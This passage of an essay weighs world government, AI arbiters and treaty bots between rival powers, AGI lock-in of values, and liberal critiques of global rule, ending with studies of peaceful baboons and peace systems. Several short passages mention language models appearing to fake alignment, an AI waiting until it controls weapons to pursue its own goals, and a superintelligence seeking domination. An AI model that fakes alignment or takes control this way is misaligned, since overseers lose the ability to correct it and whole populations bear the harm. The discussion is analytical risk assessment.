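The first reason is realistic. The second is about how good the long-term future would be, which has little bearing on peace. Peace depends more on whether the countries left out, which would include China, are able to fight. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent arms races, because if one country develops AI-powered weapons, others have a reason to follow. A coalition of democracies might therefore be less likely to become a tyranny but more likely to provoke a war while it is forming.

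MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this danger and suggest that outsiders should receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to offer, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that security agreements often include clear benefits to persuade members to join or stay. Credible reassurance is harder because the project must promise how it will act once nobody can resist it.

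*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests writing respect for sovereignty into the AI's specification, but warns that existing training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also warns that if the United States could make binding commitments, adversaries might demand unreasonable ones.

MacAskill and Hadshar advise giving each member a fixed share of the votes, larger for some countries than for others. If every person had a vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take control, and AGI might make very rapid growth possible through artificial wombs or digital citizens. If every country had one vote, people in about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American. They admit that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate. The American union broke down over a similar problem, when the slave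 states saw that they were losing parity with the free states.

Their last suggestion is to make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. People could then design a permanent government more carefully and with help from AGI. They cite as a precedent Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. But Intelsat had no power over the states that negotiated its permanent rules. Members that benefited from a world government's interim rules would have little reason to change them, and nobody outside could force them to. The deadline might hold if the AI refused to obey the board after that date, but everyone would then rely on the AI to enforce the constitution against its own board.

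### Letting AI enforce a settlement

The second piece, *Freeing Thucydides*, proposes giving AI that kind of role between rival powers. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a leading power goes to war with a rising one while it can still win. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps. One country might outgrow the others, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario. But the essay argues that if nobody is sure of winning, every side would gain by using AI to negotiate a settlement. Each would give up its hard power (its ability to coerce others by force) in exchange for the best terms it could get.

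The argument builds on Fearon and Powell's point that rivals often fight because they cannot trust each other's promises or claims. An enforcer could detect and punish broken promises. It could also check secret information from both sides without passing it on. In 1904, such an arbiter could have studied Japan's war plan and told Russia only that Japan had an even chance of winning.

Rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to play this role. The people who run such an institution have their own loyalties, and their successors may ignore its rules. The essay argues that an AI in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it would follow a particular set of rules indefinitely.

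MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two versions of this. Third-party "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement, or each country could verifiably build the agreement into its own automated forces. The second version would help in the earlier example of shifting power, in which B cannot credibly promise to be content with its share once it becomes stronger. If B's robot army were built not to attack A, B's next government could not break the promise without first replacing the army. A would need to be able to detect such a replacement in advance.

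According to the essay, the plan needs AIs that can work out such a deal and people who trust them. It argues that conflicting goals wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because the AIs could settle them by a weighted lottery, as in Powell's account of indivisible prizes. If a government forbade its AIs to bargain, its leaders could still negotiate in person or use other systems.

Countries could reach the settlement in stages, perhaps by letting AI monitor one kind of weapon and then extending the arrangement to others. The essay predicts that small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, possibly very quickly, because everyone would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge.

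That expectation is doubtful if countries disagree about the future. A government that expects to be much stronger in ten years will sign a permanent agreement only if the terms already reflect that growth. If its rival expects to be the stronger one, there may be no terms that both would accept. AI forecasts could narrow the disagreement if both governments believed them.

### What a leader would have to believe

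The essay concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave. Two countries could train a new AI together, but one of them might secretly sabotage it, and every method of checking needs checking too. The essay argues that verification only has to be good enough for the parties to agree, not perfect. Very capable AIs could inspect one another's weights or hold them in joint custody, which people cannot do with each other's minds.

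Ordinary testing would not provide much assurance. If an AI passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an arbiter making 100 critical decisions in a year would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. Test results would be even less informative if the AI behaved differently once it controlled real weapons.

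How much assurance a state needs before accepting an AI arbiter depends on the alternative and on what happens if the AI fails. Suppose that two equal rivals dispute a prize worth 100 and that an AI arbiter would give each of them 50. Without it, each can expect 30 from continued rivalry, or only 10 if the rivalry is especially destructive. If the arbiter secretly favoured one side, the other would get nothing. If it turned on both, it might kill much of their population, which is entered in the table as a loss of 200.

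| If the arbiter fails, a state gets | Confidence needed if rivalry is worth 30 | Confidence needed if rivalry is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| −200 | 92% | 84% |

Desperation can therefore lead a leader to accept a considerable risk of being cheated. It is a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe, although a frightened leader may not weigh the two risks so carefully.

Experts disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI and suffer extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment as a result. The researchers were giving opinions, and they were not asked about a carefully tested arbiter. But in the example, a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome would be too high unless the alternative was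 dire.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that people will find it harder to notice bad behaviour as AI surpasses them. In some early experiments, language models appeared to fake signs of alignment. An AI that did this successfully could wait until it controlled the weapons before pursuing its own goals.

According to the essay, leaders will come to trust AI because their armies and economies will already depend on it. These systems would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. But trusting an AI to run a power grid is different from trusting a jointly built AI with the country's survival. A leader would also find it hard to tell whether advice to disarm was good or came from a system that a rival had corrupted. MacAskill and Moorhouse list cyberattacks and instructions planted by insiders among the ways someone could seize an automated military.

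A narrower enforcer would be easier to accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would let states verify compliance with agreed rules without revealing sensitive information, and could optionally enforce those rules automatically. It would govern computing and have no weapons, so a failure would be less dangerous. But the hardware would need enclosures that resist tampering by determined states, and it could not enforce a settlement of a territorial dispute.

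States could also use the chips only to verify compliance. If one state committed a violation, the others would respond by other means and would probably stop complying themselves, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Using the chips only for verification requires less trust than automatic enforcement, but it leaves the great powers to police one another.

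### Whether there would be time, and who would be bound

Even a sound agreement could come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the choices and decide.

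*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that it also gives rivals more reason to negotiate. One reader of the essay replied that rivals may instead fight, because as the stakes rise they may find the danger of losing intolerable. The reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one side taking everything.

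Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 5 per cent chance of a settlement and a 10 per cent chance that war breaks out or one side gains a decisive lead. The settlement then comes first only about a third of the time. If AI doubles both chances, the outcome arrives sooner, but the odds of a settlement coming first stay the same. Those odds improve only if AI raises the chance of a settlement by a larger factor than the chance of war or a decisive lead. The essay gives no evidence that it would, and says that one side might gain a decisive advantage while the others were still building trust.

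A settlement would bind far more people than negotiated it. Its terms would reflect who held hard power at the time, so countries without advanced AI or strong armies might have little say. The essay warns that if the AIs were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. They might also extend it beyond weapons, for instance to limit cultural change. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such agreements could remain in force even if every party regretted them.

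### A peace treaty without an enforcer

A much weaker alternative would let states keep their weapons. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worry that a state might use superintelligence to fight for global domination, or that a superintelligence might do so on its own behalf. Their treaty would commit states not to declare or wage war on one another, including with AI, and would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. States could also sign an optional protocol on ending civil wars through negotiation, and a companion convention would ban AGI and superintelligence weapons.

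Carayannis and Draper expect states to join partly because they would benefit from peace and partly because they would want to look civilised. They draw on research in British and American archives, which found that both motives led the two governments to ratify the 1949 Geneva Conventions. But those conventions regulate how states fight, and giving up war is a greater sacrifice. Germany, Italy and Japan all joined the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, yet all three had launched wars of conquest by the end of 1939.

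The new treaty would send complaints to the United Nations, where a great power could veto any action against itself. Draper (2020) conceded in an earlier version of the paper that the strategy cannot cope with non-state actors.

Carayannis and Draper also make the more unusual claim that the treaty might influence a superintelligence directly, by showing it that humanity values peace. They suggest that a young superintelligence might be invited to sign. This is highly speculative. An AI that obeyed one government would probably follow its orders regardless of the treaty, and an AI with hostile goals could understand the treaty and still ignore it.

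A treaty without an enforcer would have a better chance if no government wanted superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to build it is a trust dilemma, in which rational states would hold back if they had even limited trust that others were doing the same. If so, verification might be enough, and enforcement would rarely be needed. But this depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

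## Would a world government be worth having?

A world government could keep the peace and still be worse than the wars it prevented. Waltz feared that people might find life under one worse than death, and philosophers had similar fears long before nuclear weapons existed.

### Kant's preference for a league

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant accepted something like the domestic analogy. He thought reason required states to submit to common laws, as individuals do, until one state included every people on Earth. Yet he recommended only a league of free republics, which would renounce war with one another, keep their independence and let others join over time. He admitted that war could still break out at any time, because the league could not compel its members.

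One of Kant's reasons for not proposing a world republic was that states did not want one. He also believed that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so if states merged under a single power, it would become a soulless despotism, destroy whatever was good in people and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted peace to rest on a balance between vigorous competitors, and he associated the peace of despotism with "the graveyard of freedom".

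In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls cited Kant and expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. He added little argument of his own.

Kant's premise about size looks weaker today. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and it has been an electoral democracy since its first general election in 1951–52, apart from 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s. Size alone does not make a government despotic, though India's example does not show that a government of 8 billion people would stay free. Kant also expected a world despotism to collapse, which leaves some hope because people would get another chance, but more recent critics fear a despotism that never collapses.

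### Tyranny without neighbours

The American economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control every part of life, did not last longer. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war Hitler chose to start. Stalin and Mao, who were less reckless abroad, ruled until they died.

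Their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms ended with the break-up of the Soviet Union. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because it was unworkable, as is commonly believed. These systems were most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

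Caplan thinks the main reason was that freer countries existed alongside them. Senior officials travelled, saw that foreigners were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it then learns little from others and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Under a world government, officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

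He estimated the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
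| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

On these figures, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely if the world unites as it is if the number of countries stays the same. They also imply that Caplan put the chance of unification at 20 per cent at most, since a higher chance would by itself push the overall risk of tyranny above 5 per cent. He called the numbers guesswork and wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. He still thought that people who want the world to unite against other catastrophes should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

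Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become. He thought it highly implausible that one country could conquer the world with a breakthrough in AI, because it could not keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. In MacAskill and Hadshar's AGI project scenario, a country could do so. If that is possible, keeping the world divided does not keep the risk of lasting tyranny as low as 0.1 per cent, and Bostrom's suggestion becomes much more persuasive.

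Another reply is that dictatorships are less durable than Caplan supposes. *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tentatively concludes from history that they are not very stable, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after a government's first few generations of leaders. The essay acknowledges that this impression is informal and that there is no good historical example of a large, isolated, recent democracy. It suggests several comparisons, including Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and stayed in power until shortly after American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. The shoguns were authoritarian rather than totalitarian, and they had enemies at home, but their history fits Caplan's claim that isolation helps a regime survive.

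### Nowhere else to go

People may want to leave a government even if it is not totalitarian. Ilya Somin, an American law professor who dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, objected to world government in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017). He developed the argument in a later essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation.

He compares voting at the ballot box with "voting with your feet", or moving to a place with better laws. One vote hardly ever changes an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. People who move will live under different laws, so they have a strong reason to learn about them. A world government would take away this choice. It would also make voters' ignorance more harmful, because people who know little about their own government would have to judge policy for every continent.

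The possibility of leaving also puts pressure on governments, which compete for workers and investment and can copy a neighbour's success. Somin cites a proposed global minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies as an example of how a world government might limit this competition, and he thinks the tax would be harmful. Its supporters think competition is the problem, because each country has to undercut the others and all of them lose revenue. Competition between governments can therefore protect people from bad laws or prevent useful ones, and a world government would reduce both effects.

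Relatively few people use the right to leave. The United Nations estimated that about 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Many others would move if another country admitted them, and a world government might open those borders. Somin accepts that it might but doubts that it would, since many governments restrict movement even inside their own territory. He would rather countries opened their borders by agreement.

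But the ability to leave matters more than the small number of migrants suggests, because even a few departures can have a large effect. Roughly 3 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and when others found a way out through Hungary in 1989, the government fell within months. If a world government kept today's national borders closed and then became oppressive, people would face the disadvantages of both systems, since they could not move freely between countries and no country would be outside its rule.

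Somin's worst fear is also dictatorship. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming one in any year, which makes the chance over a century about 63 per cent. (Somin gives 37 per cent, but that is the chance that democracy survives.) Caplan's 25 per cent over a thousand years works out at only about 3 per cent a century if the risk is constant. Somin's figure is only an illustration, and it covers any dictatorship, while Caplan counts only totalitarian ones that last a millennium. Even so, the gap shows how little anyone knows about this risk. Somin adds that most people have little or no experience of stable democracy. He thinks the world's average level of political development is closer to Germany's in 1933 than to that of the United States or Western Europe today.

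He also denies that the world needs to take the risk. A handful of major powers produce most greenhouse gases and own most banks, and each knows that an agreement would collapse without it, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. He cites the 1987 agreement on the ozone layer and the World Trade Organization as successes. His argument works well for problems in which countries are tempted to let others do the work, but less well for war. The Baruch Plan needed the agreement of only two great powers, and it failed because neither could trust the other to keep its promises.

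### One basket

Robin Hanson, another American economist, worries more about decay than oppression. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that governments were once too weak to run most of life, so societies competed, and this competition made their cultures adapt. Stronger government could let a society continue with much less competition, and its culture could then drift in harmful directions for a long time before anything corrected it.

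Hanson applies this to the whole world in *Beware Competent World Govt*. He had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid people to settle in space, but he thought existing forms of government were too incompetent on that scale to last. He now worries more about a competent world government. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If it works as he hopes, it could make much larger governments practical, perhaps including a world government. If a world government aimed only to preserve itself and please its residents, it might prevent any rival from appearing while humanity dwindled comfortably to extinction.

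Hanson accepts that the same system could do a great deal of good. If its goal ruled out the collapse of civilisation, it might reverse cultural decline, and he cannot think of a more promising remedy. He offers no data on how much past progress depended on competition between governments, or on how much of that competition had to involve war. A limited world government that controlled only weapons would leave countries free to try different schools, laws and economic policies.

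Whether separate governments are safer than a single world government depends on whether their mistakes spread. Suppose, for illustration, that any government has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake that ruins its society. A world government then has a 10 per cent chance of ruining everyone. With five independent governments, the chance that all five make such a mistake is only 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent, and if its mistake is to start a nuclear war or release an engineered disease, it may ruin the other four as well. Hanson and Somin's argument is strong for mistakes that stay within a country's borders, but supporters of world government are mostly concerned with mistakes that spread.

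### Fear as a route to power

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, gave a religious version of the case against world government in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he spoke about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. Thiel speculated that such a tyrant would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe, and that frightened people would accept a world state that promised peace and safety and stopped dangerous science. He thought that a final war and a world tyranny were both real dangers, and that fear of the war was leading people towards the tyranny.

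People who do not share his reading of the Bible have no reason to accept the prophecy, but Caplan makes a similar argument without it. He thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that a grave danger demands great sacrifices. In February 1933, for example, Hitler's government used a fire at the German parliament to justify suspending civil liberties. Tyrants can exploit real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so the argument is a good reason to limit emergency powers but does not help anyone judge how great a danger is.

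Thiel's critics also question his own part in this. Earlier that year, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether his companies were building tools that the Antichrist would want to use. Thiel said he did not think he was doing that.

Religious opposition would be a practical problem for a world government even if the prophecy is false. In the *Left Behind* novels, the Antichrist becomes secretary-general of the United Nations and turns it into a world government. The series has sold tens of millions of copies, mostly in the United States. If millions of citizens considered a world government satanic, it would lack the sense of belonging that Niebuhr thought every government needs, and trying to suppress their churches would seem to confirm their belief.

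### Why a bad world government might never end

Past tyrannies have fallen to foreign armies, to revolts, or to divisions among their own officials. Others softened after a leader's death. A world government would have no foreign armies to fear, and technology might remove the other dangers too.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance by itself would do much to help totalitarian governments stay in power, because they could already deal with open dissent. After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to Soviet rule came from secret sceptics inside the party who might one day lead it. Caplan is more worried about technologies that would deal with such people, such as brain scans that reveal disloyal thoughts or genetic screening for obedience. Drugs that stopped leaders from ageing would avoid the problem of succession.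 He thinks that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

AI might allow a regime to preserve its aims without relying on anyone to stay alive. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to store a detailed set of values without error, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. "Lock-in" means fixing institutions or values for so long that later people cannot change them.

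A human regime has to pass its aims from one leader to the next. If each new leader has a 90 per cent chance of being faithful to the founder, the chance that ten in a row will be faithful is only about 35 per cent. A machine can keep several copies of its goals, compare them and correct any that have changed. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, and that the system resets every copy each year to the majority version. With five copies, the goals are lost only if at least three are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about 1 in 100,000. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 2 billion.

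Copying would help only if the copies failed independently, and a design flaw or a successful hacker could affect them all at once. A government also needs someone to carry out its aims. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Loyal machines would not refuse unless their designers had built them to refuse unlawful orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that engineers can align AI, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They also assume that the institution is strong enough to defeat any challenger, as a world government with a monopoly of force would be.

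Tyranny belongs in the same class of danger as extinction if it is permanent. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a world trapped for ever under a bad government would lose that potential even if everyone survived. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* follows Ord on this. A well-meaning government could do similar damage by making its mistakes permanent. If a world authority had locked in the laws of 1795, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere.

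A world government prevents war only while it holds together, so its founders have a reason to make it as stable as they can. But the more stable it is, the harder it is for later generations to remove if it goes wrong. It could in principle protect elections and free speech as firmly as it protected its control of weapons, but its founders would have to get those rules right at the start.

### Why the risk might be worth taking

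Defenders of world government point out that a world of separate states already contains tyrannies. North Koreans cannot vote out their government, they risk their lives if they try to leave, and the principle of state sovereignty discourages outsiders from interfering. Most people living under such a government gain little from the existence of freer countries.

The political theorist Luis Cabrera has argued since *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that people need institutions above the state to secure their rights. In *The Humble Cosmopolitan* (2020) he describes how activists from India's Dalit communities, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, took their complaints to United Nations human rights bodies. Indian governments objected that caste was an internal matter. Cabrera thinks people should be able to challenge their own state before a wider democratic authority.

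Europe has a limited version of this. People in 46 countries can bring a case against their own government at the European Court of Human Rights. But the court depends on governments to obey its rulings, and Russia ignored many of them before the Council of Europe, which oversees the court, expelled Russia in 2022. A world court with its own police could have done more for Russians who won their cases, but it would also have the kind of power that Kant and Caplan feared.

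Tännsjö would make that power democratic, with an elected world parliament controlling a government that dealt with global injustice and environmental damage as well as war. Elections would let people remove bad rulers without having to leave, and national governments could no longer use sovereignty to protect oppression. This answers Somin's objection only while elections remain free. Even if Tännsjö is right about the founding of a world democracy, Caplan could still ask what it would be like after three hundred years.

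Federal safeguards are meant to deal with that danger. A constitution could give the world government a short list of powers and leave everything else to states, which could resist if it went beyond that list. Somin expects such limits to weaken, because crises create demands for central action and politicians defend states' rights mainly when it suits them. American history supports his prediction, as federal spending rose from about 3 per cent of national output in the 1920s to more than 20 per cent today. But a stronger centre does not always mean less freedom. The United States remained a democracy as its central government grew, and that government used its power to end slavery and, a century later, legal segregation in the South.

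Federalism also creates a risk of civil war. States strong enough to resist a tyrannical central government may be strong enough to fight a legitimate one, as the Southern states did in 1861. Disarming the states to prevent civil war makes tyranny easier, so the founders of a world government cannot reduce both risks as far as they would like.

Some people who value liberty highly think that survival may require less of it. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) describes what he considers one of the few strong arguments against his own libertarian views. He expects technology to lead to something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", because it keeps letting people produce larger effects at lower cost, and they can use almost any tool for harm. Among 8 billion people, at least one would then choose to destroy everyone. Banning the most dangerous technologies may fail because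 nobody can foresee them all, and defence usually costs more than attack. Huemer suggests that the remaining option may be to watch everyone closely at all times, including government officials.

Despite the title, Huemer does not defend concentration camps or censorship, and he ends by asking readers for a better solution. His argument is about surveillance within a state and does not mention a world government, but it seems to lead towards one, because a country that refused to watch its citizens could be where someone destroyed the world. One reader objected that states have been by far the most effective means of killing people on a large scale. Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves the danger from individuals unsolved.

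Huemer calculates that if humanity survives for a million years with a population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion people are still to be born. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. But the same figure makes permanent tyranny look equally terrible, because those 100 trillion people would have to live under it. The number of future people makes both dangers more important, but it doesn't show which is worse.

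Bostrom recognised a trade-off. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his views, one reader quoted his statement that the case for global governance and surveillance is "roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true". If the hypothesis is false, and no future invention makes devastation nearly certain under the present order, that part of the case disappears but the danger of tyranny remains.

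Hanson thinks people have too readily assumed that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 reply to Bostrom, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared how deadly weapons are for their price and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is fair evidence about the past, but much weaker evidence about inventions that do not exist yet. Hanson also warned that extreme cases make bad law, and that it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that favour stronger government against those that favour weaker government.

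### A break-even calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic war is 20 per cent if states stay independent and 5 per cent under a world government, but that the world government adds a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the war would be as bad as the tyranny, perhaps because nobody would survive it, world government removes 15 points of expected harm and adds 10, so it is worth having. If humanity would recover from the war, so that the war is only 0.3 times as bad, world government removes 4.5 points and still adds 10, and people should reject it. The harm removed equals the harm added when the war is two-thirds as bad as the tyranny.

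Small changes to the other assumptions can also reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Harm removed | Harm added | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War is as bad as permanent tyranny | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| War is 0.3 times as bad | 4.5 | 10 | No |
| War is as bad, but its chance falls from 10% to 2.5% | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| War is as bad, but treaties alone would cut its chance to 12% | 7 | 10 | No |
| War is 0.3 times as bad, and 6 of the 10 points of tyranny risk exist without a world government | 4.5 | 4 | Yes |

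The writers discussed here disagree about all of these inputs. Huemer is concerned with extinction, from which there is no recovery. Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make war the lesser evil even if it killed everyone. The time horizon also matters, because someone who cares mainly about people alive today may consider a war that kills a billion of them worse than a tyranny that most of them would survive, however long the tyranny lasts.

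Somin's faith in cooperation between great powers corresponds to the row on treaties. If treaties can remove much of the risk of war, a world government should get credit only for the further reduction it brings. If Hanson is right to doubt that the danger is growing, the starting risk is lower, and the history of civil wars is a reason to doubt that a world government could cut it by three-quarters. Bostrom's suggestion to Caplan strengthens the case for a world government. If independent states are already at risk of conquest by a tyrant, perhaps one armed with advanced AI, a democratic world government adds less danger than it seems to, or might even reduce it.

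*Singleton* points out that better safeguards change the decision only if they move the risk of tyranny from one side of the break-even point to the other. When war is as bad as tyranny, the example favours world government at any added risk below 15 per cent, so reducing that risk from 10 to 8 per cent would be welcome but would not affect the choice. When war is 0.3 times as bad as tyranny, safeguards would have to cut the added risk from 10 per cent to below 4.5 per cent. Nobody could confirm that reduction until the government had been in power for a long time.

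## Have attitudes to violence changed before, and did war decline with them?

The other route to peace is to make people less willing to fight. This will fail if nature fixes how violent people are, but it looks more promising if attitudes to violence have already softened and war has declined as a result.

### What biology settles

In 1986 an international group of scholars met in Seville and signed *The Seville Statement*, a declaration on violence for the United Nations' Year of Peace. They rejected five claims as "scientifically incorrect":

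- Humans inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors.
- Genes programme people for war or other violence.
- Evolution favoured aggression more than other kinds of behaviour.
- Humans have a "violent brain".
- War comes from instinct or from any single motive.

The signatories pointed out that some societies have gone centuries without war, and concluded that biology does not make it inevitable. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted their declaration in 1989. Some critics complained that the signatories had attacked a straw man, since nobody believed war was unavoidable. Defenders replied in *A Progress Report* that many young people did believe it.

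Azar Gat, an Israeli scholar of war, accepts the conclusion but not all of the reasoning in *Is War in Our Nature?* (2019). He agrees that Freud was wrong to see violence as a drive that needs release. The Swiss and the Swedes have not fought another country for two centuries and show no sign of needing to, whereas people deprived of food soon suffer. But he thinks the signatories were wrong to write that violence is "neither in our evolutionary legacy nor in our genes". He argues that humans evolved the ability to cooperate, to compete peacefully and to fight, and that they choose whichever they expect to work best. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's survey of 49 simple hunter-gatherer societies. Lethal conflict between groups occurred in 59 per cent of them, and so did negotiation between groups.

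In *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, the British primatologist Richard Wrangham (2018) distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry or frightened response to a threat, as in a bar fight, from proactive aggression, a planned attack to gain something. Humans have a low tendency to reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees, but both species have a high tendency to proactive aggression. Wrangham thinks the quarrel between followers of Hobbes and of Rousseau never ended because each side was describing a different kind of violence.

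He adds that planned killing seems to be more frequent in war. A general can calmly approve an invasion months before it begins, so making people slower to anger would probably do more to prevent brawls than wars. To prevent planned attacks, reformers would have to change what people want or what they expect to gain by force. No single instinct prevents such a change. Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham argue in *The evolutionary anthropology of war* that war arises from several evolved tendencies, such as fear of outsiders and loyalty to one's own group, which respond to circumstances.

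### A troop of baboons that changed

*A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes a baboon troop whose habits changed by accident. In the early 1980s, some males of the troop, which lived in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve, went each morning to a tourist lodge's rubbish pit, where they competed with another troop for food. These males were more aggressive than those that stayed away. Infected meat from the pit then caused a tuberculosis outbreak, which by 1986 had killed all the males that fed there, 46 per cent of the troop's adult males, but no other member of the troop.

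Male baboons leave the troop they were born in at adolescence and join another. By 1993, newcomers had replaced all the males that had survived the outbreak. Sapolsky and Share observed ten males in the troop between 1993 and 1996. They compared these males with 31 in a troop about 50 kilometres away, and with 19 from the same troop before the outbreak.

The overall rate of aggression was about the same, but males attacked females less often, and high-ranking males were less inclined to bully those far below them. Males and females groomed one another more than in the distant troop. Low-ranking males also lacked the raised stress hormones found in the troop before the outbreak.

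The newcomers apparently picked up these habits after they arrived. At first, the five whose arrival Sapolsky and Share could follow treated females as roughly as twelve newcomers to the comparison groups did, so the troop was probably not attracting gentler males. But its females groomed newcomers sooner and sat near them more often than females in the comparison groups did. Sapolsky and Share think the newcomers either copied the resident males or relaxed because the females treated them well. They also checked whether the troop behaved this way because the outbreak had left it with about two females for every male. In published data, other troops with at least that ratio behaved like ordinary baboons.

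This observational study of one troop shows that a group's habits can outlast the individuals who began them, even in a notoriously aggressive species. It concerns how baboons treat members of their own group, and does not show that the troop had become more peaceful towards its neighbours. Sapolsky and Share suspected that the habits were fragile, and that a male who exploited the others' tolerance, or many newcomers arriving at once, might destroy them.

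### Neighbours that do not fight

Some societies have stopped fighting their neighbours. Fry, Souillac and colleagues call a cluster of such societies a "peace system" in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships* (2021). The Nordic countries have not fought one another since 1815, and Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without fighting. The tribes of the Upper Xingu in Brazil speak languages from four groups, but they trade, intermarry and hold ceremonies together.

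Fry and colleagues found 16 well-documented peace systems and compared them with 30 societies drawn at random from a standard list of 186 cultures. They scored each case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on features that might help keep the peace.

| Feature | Peace systems | Comparison societies | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and norms against war | 3.67 | 2.84 | Yes |
| Shared identity | 3.06 | 2.25 | Yes |
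| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Institutions above the separate societies | 2.91 | 2.47 | No |
| Peaceful ways of managing conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 | No |

They also used machine learning to rank the features by how well each separated the two groups. Norms against war ranked first, with nearly twice the weight of the next feature, rituals that express peace.

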